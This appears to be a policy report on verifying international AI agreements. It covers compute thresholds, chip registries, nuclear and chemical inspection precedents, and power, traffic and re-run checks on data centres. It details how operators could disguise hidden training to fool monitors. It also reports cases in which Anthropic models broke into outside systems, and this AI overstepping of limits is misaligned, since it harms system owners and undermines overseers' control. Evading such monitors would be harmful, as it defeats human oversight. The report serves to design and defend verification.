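California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of the gap. It covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review. All covered developers must publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model. Large developers also send the state's emergency office assessments of catastrophic risk, which they may file confidentially, according to LexBlog.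 A California State Assembly analysis found that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures, so officials may struggle to compare companies' filings.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the thinking behind SB 53. Companies know the technology best, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and it gives government bodies powers to check. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, although New York's does not apply until January 2027. All three laws concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), none of which would show an inspector where the chips are.

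Release is too late to register a model, because companies use their best models internally first. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed test scores for three unreleased internal models from August, September and November. The November model scored 186.3 on Anthropic's combined capability measure, against 179.4 for its best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). China's registration rules would not cover such a model. The EU's might not either, because the AI Act governs models that a supplier places on the European market. California would learn something about it from confidential risk assessments, which cover internal use, but might not get a registry entry for the model itself.

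### What Kaplan's figures do to compute thresholds

The figures on internal models came from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. It also weakened the case for the most common registration trigger, the amount of computation used in training. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outside estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, added that many took far fewer. The totals include the later stages of training, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, so Anthropic did not get below 10²⁶ by leaving those stages out.

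The compute used in a single training run has become a bad guide to capability, mostly because algorithms have improved. Kaplan thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in one run, even if it didn't limit the pace of its research. Overall compute still matters a great deal, because companies use enormous amounts of it to run experiments and generate training data.

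A law with a threshold of 10²⁶ therefore misses most of a leading company's new models. Anthropic still counts as a frontier developer in California if one of its models has exceeded the threshold, but it would not have to publish a transparency report for the models below it. The European threshold of 10²⁵ probably still covers most of its new models. If algorithms keep improving, that threshold will eventually miss most new models too.

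The figures also show how little outsiders can establish on their own. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training runs on the forum LessWrong, had put Anthropic's Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. After the disclosure Nesov suspected that the true figure was about 7.5 × 10²⁵, which would put the models below California's threshold instead of above it. Half of the correction came from assuming fewer chips and half from the number format, because a chip can do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Outsiders had made a similar mistake before. In March 2025 the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted a writer whom Anthropic had contacted to say that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ model.

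Even suppliers that know how much computing they used need a common rule for counting it. The European total includes computing used to generate synthetic training data. California's covers the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material changes, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A supplier that spent 6 × 10²⁵ operations on training and 5 × 10²⁵ on generating the data could honestly report 1.1 × 10²⁶ to the EU and 6 × 10²⁵ to California. An international register would have to specify which activities count and the number format.

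The obvious response is to lower the threshold, and Anthropic has called since June 2026 for one of 10²⁵ FLOPs. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that this would burden smaller developers and be about 100 times below the leading models, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports. Kaplan's figures, published four days after Sacks spoke, weaken the objection about leading models for most Claude models. The objection about smaller developers has some force if crossing the threshold brings expensive audits, but much less if it means filling in a form. A register could therefore have a low threshold for entry and a higher one for inspection.

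California's technology department must report to the legislature by 1 January 2027 on whether to update the state's definitions (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). Under the law, the department must aim for definitions that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer" (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*). A compute threshold meets that test only if those parties can see the computing site's records. Outside estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of four, as Nesov's revision shows.

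### Capability, spending and chips as triggers

Governments worry about a model's capability, but a developer can measure it properly only after training, which is too late for a registry entry due before the run starts. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using an earlier measurement, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Lower loss means better predictions, and companies could agree not to go below certain values until they can monitor their models well enough.

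Kaplan replied that loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a loss of 0.876 and scores 137 on Anthropic's capability measure, while its o3 has a worse loss, 0.902, but scores 149. A loss limit set between the two would stop GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. A company could also make its loss look worse with almost no effect on sales, because customers don't choose models by their pretraining loss. To look weak on a general capability test, it would have to sell a worse product or lie to an auditor. Loss is therefore best used as the register's early warning of a strong model.

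A registration threshold based on spending would cover a company that trains each model cheaply after thousands of expensive experiments, which is roughly the situation Kaplan describes. Accountants already know how to audit spending, and a threshold of, say, $1 billion a year on AI research would exempt university groups and small firms. But the threshold would be hard to apply to a secret government laboratory, which publishes no accounts, and it would miss a thief who spends almost nothing to copy a model's weights. It would also permit more unregistered research where wages are lower, since a billion dollars hires more engineers in Shenzhen than in San Francisco.

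An inspector can count chips before anyone switches them on. The count needs to be weighted by performance, because a new chip does the work of several old ones. The Biden order did this by setting its limit at 10²⁰ operations per second, equivalent to 100,000 chips rated at 10¹⁵ each. That limit was much too high to catch everyone who matters now, as the arithmetic of a training run shows.

The trigger for registration should depend on what is being registered. Chip capacity suits sites, and spending or total chip-hours suits developers. A model should be registered if it passes either 10²⁵ operations or an agreed capability score, whether or not the supplier plans to release it.

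### The compute ledger

Take a site with 10,000 chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ operations per second. Chips in training spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of their rating:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the site would perform 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Reaching 10²⁶ would take it 25 million seconds, or about 289 days. The table shows what happens when the developer splits the work.

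| Arrangement | Operations in 90 days | Days to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips at one site | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 289 |
| One site of 2,500 chips, counted alone | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 1,157 |
| Four such sites working on one model | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 289 |
| The same four sites, with slow links cutting utilisation to 30% | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 386 |
| 100,000 chips at one site | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 29 |

Each of the four small sites stays under the European threshold for the quarter, but the model they train together is three times over it. The ledger must therefore add up operations by model as well as by site. Splitting the work slows training because the sites have to exchange results over slower connections, but in this example training takes only a third longer. A developer could also split the work over time by training for 90 days, closing the entry and starting a "new" model from the old weights, so the entry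 includes a field for the starting model to help catch this.

The body can also use the ledger to compare the computing a site could have done with what its operator says it did. Over 90 days, 10,000 chips can supply 21.6 million chip-hours. The operator reports how many each job used, and the body examines any chip-hours not accounted for. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log all their computing this way, recording the user, model and chip type for each job. They think a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%.

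Six per cent of the chip-hours at the 10,000-chip site could produce about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, well under any threshold in force. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same percentage could produce 1.9 × 10²⁵, enough to train a model whose developer would have to notify the EU. The ledger therefore provides the least assurance at the largest sites, where inspectors would need other ways to check what the chips are doing.

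### What the IAEA missed in Iraq

Nuclear inspectors have lived with this kind of bookkeeping for half a century. Over a set period, they calculate how much material a plant has failed to account for:

unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The IAEA compares the result with 8 kilograms of plutonium, the amount from which it estimates a state could make a bomb. Measurement error makes this comparison difficult at large plants, as it would for a compute ledger at large data centres. A plant that separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. The agency therefore supplements its accounting with cameras, seals and frequent visits.

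Before 1991, inspectors visited Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, about twice a year and accounted for the declared reactor fuel. Their agreement limited them to agreed points in declared facilities. In other buildings at Tuwaitha, and at undeclared sites such as Tarmiya, Iraqi engineers were working on enriching uranium for a weapon. One of their methods used giant electromagnets. Few people were looking for this method because the United States had abandoned it after the Second World War.

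After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country in April 1991. That June, a team photographed trucks carrying the magnets away from a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq's declarations about its fuel had been largely correct but far from complete.

In 1992 the IAEA's board began requiring states to declare a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. Previously, they could wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The site entry above also has an early deadline, because a data centre can go from an empty field to a working cluster in months. It is due when the operator orders the chips or the power.

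In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that states can accept on top of their existing obligations. It widens the declaration to include uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, and fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can ask to see other locations with 24 hours' notice, or a building on a site they are already visiting with two hours' notice. They can also wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles. More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force, but it is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in February 2021.

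An AI agreement could likewise extend its declarations to cover orders for networking equipment and cooling systems, and large research groups that say they have no big training runs. It would also need to give inspectors the right to visit unregistered sites. Otherwise, they would be as limited as the inspectors at Tuwaitha were before 1991.

### Finding chips that nobody declared

The verification body could search for hidden data centres or track AI chips from manufacture onward. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends doing both but relying mainly on tracking chips. Covert data centres may be hard to detect, and distributed training lets several small ones act as one large one. The chip supply chain is narrow, with TSMC in Taiwan making most of the world's advanced AI chips and three firms making nearly all the specialised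 memory they need.

Scher and Thiergart would first establish where the chips are, through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the factories, and then keep track of them. Inspectors could start at once by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to show that none leave. Alternatively, chips could report their own location. A chip would answer signed messages from servers in known places, and the delay would limit how far away it could be. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within one thousandth of a second means that the chip is less than 150 kilometres from the server. However, anyone who extracts the secret key with which the chip signs its replies can have another device answer from the declared address while the real chip is used elsewhere.

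With sales records, the body could do the IAEA's calculation for a whole country by adding deliveries to the opening stock, subtracting exports and scrap, and comparing the result with the number of chips inspectors count. This works for future chips if manufacturers, including China's, cooperate. It works less well for the millions already sold, some of which passed through shell companies. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took around 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024, but thought the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. A developer with 140,000 chips like those in the ledger could perform 10²⁶ operations in three weeks.

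Electricity use and satellite images are good for finding very large computing sites. Ten thousand AI chips with their cooling draw roughly 14 megawatts, about as much as a large factory, and 100,000 draw ten times that. Satellite images can show a new substation and rows of cooling units, but they cannot show whether a building holds AI chips or ordinary servers. An operator could also put a few thousand chips inside an existing data centre or a steelworks, where the extra demand would hardly be noticeable. These methods are therefore better for deciding where to look for AI chips than for ruling out their presence.

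People may be the best source of information about secret training projects. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work, and note that they have strong precedents. A secret project needs engineers, who might tell friends or former colleagues about it, or regret their work and report it. Nuclear inspectors have relied on tips too. An Iranian exile group publicly revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, before Iran had declared it. The body would need permission to accept information from governments and individuals. It would also need the means to test that information, because a rival state could plant a false lead to get inspectors into a competitor's laboratory.

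In some ways AI chips are easier to track than uranium. They come from a handful of factories and each can carry a serial number, whereas uranium is in rocks all over the world. But enriching uranium leaves traces that inspectors can find years later by wiping a wall, while a room that once held AI chips contains no evidence of what they computed. And almost everyone who buys AI chips has a legitimate use for them, while very few people need highly enriched uranium.

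A bomb needs about as much plutonium today as it did in 1991, but the computing needed for a given level of AI capability keeps falling. On LessWrong, backslashN called Kaplan's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on compute verification. Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities turn out to need, and guessed that recent improvements had cut the requirement to about a third. If the amount to worry about is 10²⁶ operations, a hidden site of 10,000 chips would need 289 days to reach it. If that amount falls to 10²⁵, a site of 1,000 chips could reach it in the same time, on about 1.4 megawatts. A search good enough to find the larger site could easily miss the smaller one.

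## Checking what registered computers are used for

Once a site is on the register, the verification body knows how many chips it holds but not what they are doing. The same 10,000 chips could answer customers' questions, train a new model or simulate the climate. The body therefore needs ways to test a claim about the workload, such as this one:

*From 1 January to 31 March 2027, the 10,000 chips at this site only answered users' requests with registered model M, or stood idle.*

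To test a claim that chips are used only for inference (answering requests), a verifier has to confirm that the declared inference took place and that the chips did nothing else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, treats these as separate problems, because evidence that the inference took place may not show whether the chips also did other work.

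The operator keeps a log of every job, recording the model, program, inputs, chips and times. Each day it sends the verifier only a fingerprint of the log, which keeps the contents secret but lets the verifier detect any later changes. The verifier can then check the log using five technical methods.

| Method | What the verifier measures | What a good result shows | What the verifier may learn | State in late 2026 |
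|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed chip reports | Fingerprints of the software and model on each chip | The chip ran approved software with the declared model | Little beyond the fingerprints | Basic versions are on sale, but may not withstand a state |
| Traffic recording | Data passing between chips | The traffic fits the declared jobs | Possibly weights, code and users' text | Research problems remain |
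| Re-running a sample | Results and duration of chosen jobs | The declared jobs were real | The contents of those jobs, unless a sealed computer hides them | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Link limits | Cables and data rates between groups of chips | The groups cannot efficiently train a large model together | The site's layout | Needs minor changes to existing equipment |
| Power monitoring | Electric current or power | The pattern fits the declared work | When the chips are busy, and perhaps some of the model's design | Tests on single chips and in simulation |

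None of the five can distinguish a model answering a customer from one generating training data for a later model, because the chips do the same work in both cases. The claim should therefore also state who received the outputs, and the verifier would have to check that against customer records.

### Signed reports from the chips

Some AI chips can produce evidence about their work. When such a chip starts, a built-in program checks that the system software is an approved version (secure boot). While a job runs, the software takes fingerprints of the model and program, and the chip signs them with a secret key stored inside it. The verifier checks the signatures and compares the fingerprints with the operator's log. If every registered chip sends an unbroken series of reports, little time is left for undeclared work.

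Baker and colleagues think that features built into chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method. But both sides have to trust the chip. A Chinese verifier would need to know that an American designer had not hidden a way to falsify the reports, and an American verifier would have the same worry about a chip from Huawei. Checking that a manufactured chip matches its published design is still a research problem. Governments might also have to replace chips that turn out to be insecure, possibly most of those now in use.

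A cheaper option is telemetry, the readings of power, temperature and memory use that chips already produce. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports that the researchers Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari used telemetry to recognise training with 98% accuracy, but that their detection rate fell to 43% against the disguise that was hardest to detect. The operator controls the software that delivers these readings, so a dishonest operator could also replay old ones. Telemetry is useful for checking operators who are careless or mildly dishonest, but it would be a weak basis for a treaty between rivals.

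### Recording traffic between chips

Chips that train a model together have to combine their results after every step, so they exchange a lot of data at regular intervals. A network tap, a device on the cable, can copy this data. The verifier then checks whether the declared jobs would have produced it.

A large site produces far too much network traffic to store. In the LessWrong discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, one contributor describes having the verifier sample a few links at a time instead, without the operator being able to predict which links or when. An operator hiding a long training run would then have to falsify the traffic on every link all the time.

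Traffic recording is the most intrusive of the five methods, because the data may include pieces of the model and users' conversations. The verifier would have to analyse the data inside a secure computer that releases only the verdict. The method also reveals little about a chip working alone, which sends very little traffic. The central task is to show from the traffic that a group of chips ran only the declared work, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

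Scher and Thiergart favour a related device, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG). It is a secure processor that sits beside the AI chip, in an enclosure that could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. It can save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the log, or control which other chips the AI chip may communicate with. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

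### Re-running a sample of the declared work

A verifier can test the log by rerunning some of the jobs it records. The verifier picks entries at random, the operator supplies the model, program and inputs, and a separate computer runs each job again. The verifier checks these materials against the fingerprints the operator filed when the job first ran, then compares the new results with the original ones.

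The verifier needs to repeat only a very small sample of the work. If it repeats 299 randomly chosen pieces and finds no mismatch, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the pieces are false, by the same arithmetic as in the halt test. If each piece is one chip-hour, the verifier repeats 299 of the 21.6 million chip-hours the site can supply in 90 days. The 1% that might still be false comes to about 3 × 10²³ operations, well below the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ for systemic risk.

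The verifier also needs to compare the time declared for each job with the time its own re-run takes. Suppose the operator declares 100 chip-hours for a job and the verifier's identical chips finish it in 80. The operator may have run the job inefficiently, or it may have used the other 20 chip-hours for something else. If a fifth of the whole site's chip-hours were unexplained in this way, they would amount to 6.2 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. To tell which explanation is right, the verifier has to know how fast the job could have run, and Baker and colleagues list estimating this as an unsolved problem. They also want tests for programs and data designed to pass a partial re-run while doing something other than what the operator logged.

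The biggest obstacle is finding a data centre for the re-running that both governments trust not to leak the operator's most valuable secrets, which would have to be brought there. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". Cryptographic proofs might eventually remove the need for such a data centre, and Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes advances in proving which model produced a response.

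### Varying outputs and repeated operations

An honest operator can fail a simple comparison, because the same model often gives different answers to the same question. Some of the variation is deliberate, because the software picks each word partly at random. The operator can make this part repeatable by recording the random numbers the software used.

The rest comes from rounding. If a calculator that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100 twice, it rounds down each time and ends at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. AI chips add billions of numbers, in an order that can depend on which other users' requests they are handling. A tiny difference can change which of two equally likely words is chosen, and the rest of the answer then changes too.

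Baker and colleagues outline options for controlling this variation, including exact replication of a model's answers. Exact replication requires the operator to fix the order of the sums, which usually slows the chips down. Without exact replication, the verifier can feed the recorded answer back into the declared model and check that the model would have given each word a high probability. This check allows for rounding differences but is less strict, because a slightly altered model might also pass.

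Chips also perform some operations more than once. Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and recalculates them later, and several chips may do the same calculation because that is faster than sending the result between them. The chips then perform more operations than the model strictly needs. A verifier that counts only the necessary operations can mistake honest repetition for hidden work, but accepting whatever repetition the operator claims would let the operator disguise hidden work as repetition. Baker and colleagues also outline ways of accounting for duplicated operations. In practice, the operator would probably have to declare them in the program itself so that the re-run includes them.

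### Limiting the links between groups of chips

A verifier can also make large-scale training impractical, so that it needs to know less about what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart consider limits on the chips' connections especially promising. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection outside the group. The slow connection can carry text but is too slow for the data that chips exchange in training.

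Suppose the limit is one megabyte a second. A group that writes 50,000 words a second needs about 0.3 megabytes a second to send them. To train a model with 100 billion weights, each group would have to share roughly one number per weight after every step. At two bytes per number, that is 200 gigabytes, which would take 2.3 days to send, and a training run has thousands of steps. Under the compute ledger's assumptions, a group working alone could perform only about 4 × 10²³ operations in 90 days.

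Inspectors can check the cables and the equipment that limits the data rate without seeing any code or any user's data. Scher and Thiergart think minor modifications to existing technology would probably be enough, although someone would have to monitor the site.

The limit would not prevent a group from adjusting an existing model. Operators would need an exception to load new models, and video services need much faster connections than text services do. The limit may become less effective over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication, for example by compressing the data or exchanging it less often. The verification body would have to review the permitted rate regularly, as it would a compute threshold.

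### What power monitoring has achieved

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found in April that no published study had measured how often power monitoring would misclassify other work as training. Researchers published several sets of results that autumn.

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 open-weight models and 25 non-AI tasks, and trained a classifier to tell the workloads apart. The chip's power draw dips briefly when it updates the model's weights at the end of each training step, which doesn't happen during inference. They then made 680 more recordings of training disguised as inference in four ways.

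Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took the opposite approach on the same type of chip by training a detector only on the declared work. The detector flagged anything else, so it needed no examples of cheating. Scher and Thiergart had suggested this kind of check in 2024. They thought identifying work from its power use would be difficult against a state but might be feasible with temporary access to the code.

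A body monitoring thousands of sites would prefer one power meter per building to a sensor on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests on simulated data whether a building's power use can show that AI training is under way. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. The software looks for this rhythm in the building's power use and follows it as it speeds up or slows down.

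| Experiment | Equipment | Without disguise | When the operator tries to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One H200 with a current sensor | Classified 97% of recordings correctly | Caught three disguises at least 99% of the time; caught the fourth 48–88% of the time, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | One H200 with a current sensor, 23.4 hours of recordings | Raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work | Caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within 3 seconds |
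| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centre with one power meter | Caught at least 96% of training, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute periods | Missed up to 73% of five-minute periods under the strongest of the disguises, and 13% of runs after a full day |

Disguises also slow training. Those that Gargiulo and Kulp tried reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. The disguise that worked best against the building's meter required 93% more computing to train an equally good model. At the 10,000-chip site, that would lengthen a run of 10²⁶ operations from 289 days to about 558. Kimpson and colleagues measured this increase on a very small model, so it may be quite different for frontier models.

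False alarms could overwhelm inspectors. The test produced one in 8.8 hours. If each of the 10,000 chips had its own sensor and that rate held, the site would produce more than 1,100 an hour. The true rate is uncertain because the test included less than half an hour of declared inference, and the rest was idle time. The building's meter would also produce about three false alarms a day at every honest site if its rate were 1% per five-minute period. Kimpson and colleagues addressed this by adding up the evidence over many periods, which cut false alarms to about one for every thousand honest sites and kept the rate low however long the verifier watched.

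An alarm also doesn't prove that anyone trained a model. Kimpson's detector raised alarms almost constantly while the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI. A chip's own power management can look like training on the building's meter, and so can large batches of inference that run in a regular cycle. Inspectors should treat alarms as the IAEA treats anomalies in nuclear accounts, as a reason to ask the operator for an explanation.

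A detector that raises no alarm may be broken. Kimpson's method depends on recordings of honest work, which the verifier has to make on the operator's own chips. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm level, the detector missed the best-hidden training completely, with no sign of a fault. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the recordings being made, spread them over several days, and later run known training to check that the alarm goes off. This test training has to resemble the well-hidden kind, because the faulty detector still detected ordinary training.

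The building's meter has to take a reading at least twice a second, with each reading averaged over no more than half a second. If a battery evens out the power supply, inspectors also have to install the meter between the battery and the chips, or the rhythm may disappear before it reaches the meter.

None of these experiments monitored a real training run across thousands of chips. Kimpson's test model had 168 million weights, and the disguises in that study did not adapt to the detector. A government could hire a team to study the detector and design disguises to evade it. The results justify trials at working data centres, but they are not yet strong enough for one state to accuse another of cheating.

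### How much hidden work a meter can rule out

A verifier might instead ask how many operations the chips could have performed with the electricity they used. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, answered this with measurements on Nvidia A100 chips. They divided the energy into three parts:

energy used = energy for declared work + energy for hidden work + overhead

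The verifier knows only the total. The energy per operation varies with the data and the number format, so honest work could explain a wide range of readings. An A100 can perform 312 trillion operations a second in a common format. Suppose that the operator declares work at 42% of that rate. The declared operations could draw anything from about 144 to 287 watts, a gap of 143 watts. Uncertainty about the overhead adds another 41 watts. In the worst case, the operator could spend all 184 watts on hidden operations of the cheapest kind, at about half a trillionth of a joule each:

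184 watts ÷ (0.51 × 10⁻¹² joules per operation) ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second

In the worst case, the hidden work would equal 1.16 times the chip's declared capacity, which is possible because it could use a faster number format. That may be unreachable in practice, but the researchers did hide work equal to 41% of capacity while keeping the energy total the same as in an honest run, so an energy meter alone rules out very little.

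Measuring energy use is much more useful if the verifier also re-runs the declared work and measures the energy that takes. The most hidden work that could go undetected then falls from 116% of capacity to 34%. It falls to 5.9% if the verifier can also assume that the hidden work resembles the neural-network calculations that the researchers measured, and that the chip was warm throughout. At a site of 10,000 chips rated at 10¹⁵ operations per second, 34% would allow 2.6 × 10²⁵ hidden operations in 90 days, while 5.9% would allow 4.6 × 10²⁴, less than half the European threshold.

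The lower figures depend on knowing the chip's clock speed, because a chip uses more energy per operation when it runs at a higher speed and voltage. If the clock speed is unknown, the worst case is still about 100% even with re-running. Kimpson and colleagues know of no method for measuring clock speed that is ready for inspectors to use, although an antenna beside the rack might eventually work.

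### Six layers of verification

Each method fails in a different way, which is the main reason for using several. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, propose six layers:

1. Security features built into the chips
2. Network taps on the links between chips
3. Physical sensors such as power meters, combined with re-running of declared work
4. Whistleblower programmes
5. Interviews with staff
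6. National intelligence gathering

They argue that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. A state that wanted to cheat would then have to corrupt the chips, fool the taps and sensors, and keep everyone who knew about it from talking. If three layers each had a one-in-three chance of missing a violation, and their failures were independent, all three would miss it one time in 27.

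The failures may be related, though, because the second and third layers both need a trusted group of computers to analyse the evidence. A spy who got into those computers could defeat both layers. Baker and colleagues call the layers only "largely independent". The verification body should probably use separate equipment and teams for each layer, even though this costs more.

The six layers cover projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. This keeps inspectors out of universities and small firms, but it may also leave out dangerous projects as algorithms improve. The 1,000-chip site that could reach 10²⁵ operations in 289 days would already be too small to be covered.

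The human layers, such as whistleblowing and interviews, could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation because they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on the open problems. The main expenses would be replacing insecure chips, building the trusted computers, and making and installing taps and sensors. Scher and Thiergart likewise think most mechanisms they examined need years of research. Both groups assume that a government may be helping to hide the violation. A body that only checked companies, with their governments' cooperation, could start with weaker tools.

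### If the tools are not ready

A government could agree to stop training before anyone can verify what running chips are doing. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey whose writer disclaims expertise, concludes that a pause agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would later let the data centres restart.

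Inspectors can check a shutdown with simple equipment. They disconnect the power, seal the switches, install cameras and read the meter. A working site with 10,000 chips draws about 14 megawatts, so even a crude meter would show that most of the chips were off. Any remaining power draw matters, because 0.7 megawatts could run 500 chips. Inspectors would also have to check that nobody had moved the chips to an undeclared site.

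The drawback is that hospitals, companies and hundreds of millions of people use services that run on the same kinds of chips as training. Governments would be reluctant to sign an agreement that shut down all these services, and would be under pressure to abandon it after signing it.

Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. A verification body that constantly watches a site can confirm that the chips stay in place and that nobody reconnects the cables between groups of chips. It can't see what the chips are calculating, so this monitoring works best combined with limits on the links between groups. The body could keep some sites running under such limits, with inspectors present, and shut down those whose operators refused. This would permit most text services while making a large training run very slow. It requires the least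 new technology of the options short of a shutdown.

The next step would be to confirm that the chips run only permitted models. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) distinguishes this kind of check, inference-only verification, from training verification, which checks that training stays within agreed limits. Inference-only checks are probably easier and could support a complete pause on training. Lui supports work on them but warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into them. If governments wanted to allow some training, such as training small models for safety research, a system that could only confirm the absence of training would flag every permitted run as a violation.

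## Inspecting companies and testing their models

Instruments in a data centre can show that its chips served model M all quarter, but not whether the supplier ran the agreed weapons test before releasing M or kept its filters on for every user. To check those claims, inspectors have to visit the company, read its records and test the model themselves.

In late 2026, the nearest equivalents to such inspectors were Britain's AI Security Institute and METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, whose staff have tested frontier models and worked inside Anthropic. Both depend largely on the cooperation of the companies whose models they test.

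### From selection to report

Suppose a supplier claims that its filters block an agreed list of biological-weapons requests for everyone who uses model M. The verification body selects the supplier from the register, either at random or because its declarations are inconsistent. It also chooses which offices to visit, since the engineers who run the filters may work far from the chips.

The notice should give the host enough time to find the right staff but not to hide evidence. Two days might be enough for a routine visit. But an engineer can delete logs in minutes, so suppliers should file fingerprints of their logs every day, as data-centre operators would for their job records.

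A team of six might include a lead inspector, a biologist, an interviewer, two people who run model tests and one who can read the company's code. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a useful rule that a state can reject individual inspectors when the organisation first proposes them, but not after it has received notice of an inspection.

On the first morning, the team asks for a list of every route into the model, such as the public app, cloud resellers, staff and contractors, and compares it with billing and access records. The team then chooses which logs to open. The list matters because a safeguard may work on one route and be missing from another. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's filters against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Someone who tested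 only the public app during that period could have found the filters working and missed the gap.

Preparing records for an outsider can also expose problems. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems, and found three. A month later, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff found a fourth case in a set that the search had missed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

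Interviews should come after the first day with the records, when the team knows what to ask. The model tests can run at the same time.

The host will probably refuse access to something, saying this would reveal unrelated secrets. It should then have to offer an alternative, such as letting one inspector read a document without copying it. If the inspectors still can't answer their question, the lead inspector records the request, the refusal and the reason. This dispute should be limited to a few hours, because otherwise the host could prolong it until the inspection ends.

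Before leaving, the team tells the host its preliminary findings so the host can correct factual mistakes. Chemical weapons inspectors do this within 24 hours of finishing a routine inspection and write their report within ten days. The host's comments go in an annex, separate from the inspectors' findings.

When a verification body revises its findings after a company responds, it should publish, or at least keep, both versions. When Anthropic planned to change a risk report that METR had criticised, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. Two months earlier, METR (2026) had also published separate versions of its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, for the February and March texts. By contrast, Anthropic could edit METR's summary of its tests on Claude Mythos 5.1 before METR approved the final wording, and readers of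 that summary cannot tell what changed.

### How chemical weapons inspectors do it

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has three kinds of inspection that an AI body could copy. The numbers in the last row are approximate and refer to the years just before the COVID-19 pandemic.

| | Scheduled visit to a higher-risk plant | Random visit to an ordinary plant | Challenge inspection |
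|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the site | OPCW staff, according to risk | A weighted random draw | A member state that suspects a breach |
| Minimum notice | 48 hours before reaching the site | 120 hours before reaching the site | 12 hours before reaching the country |
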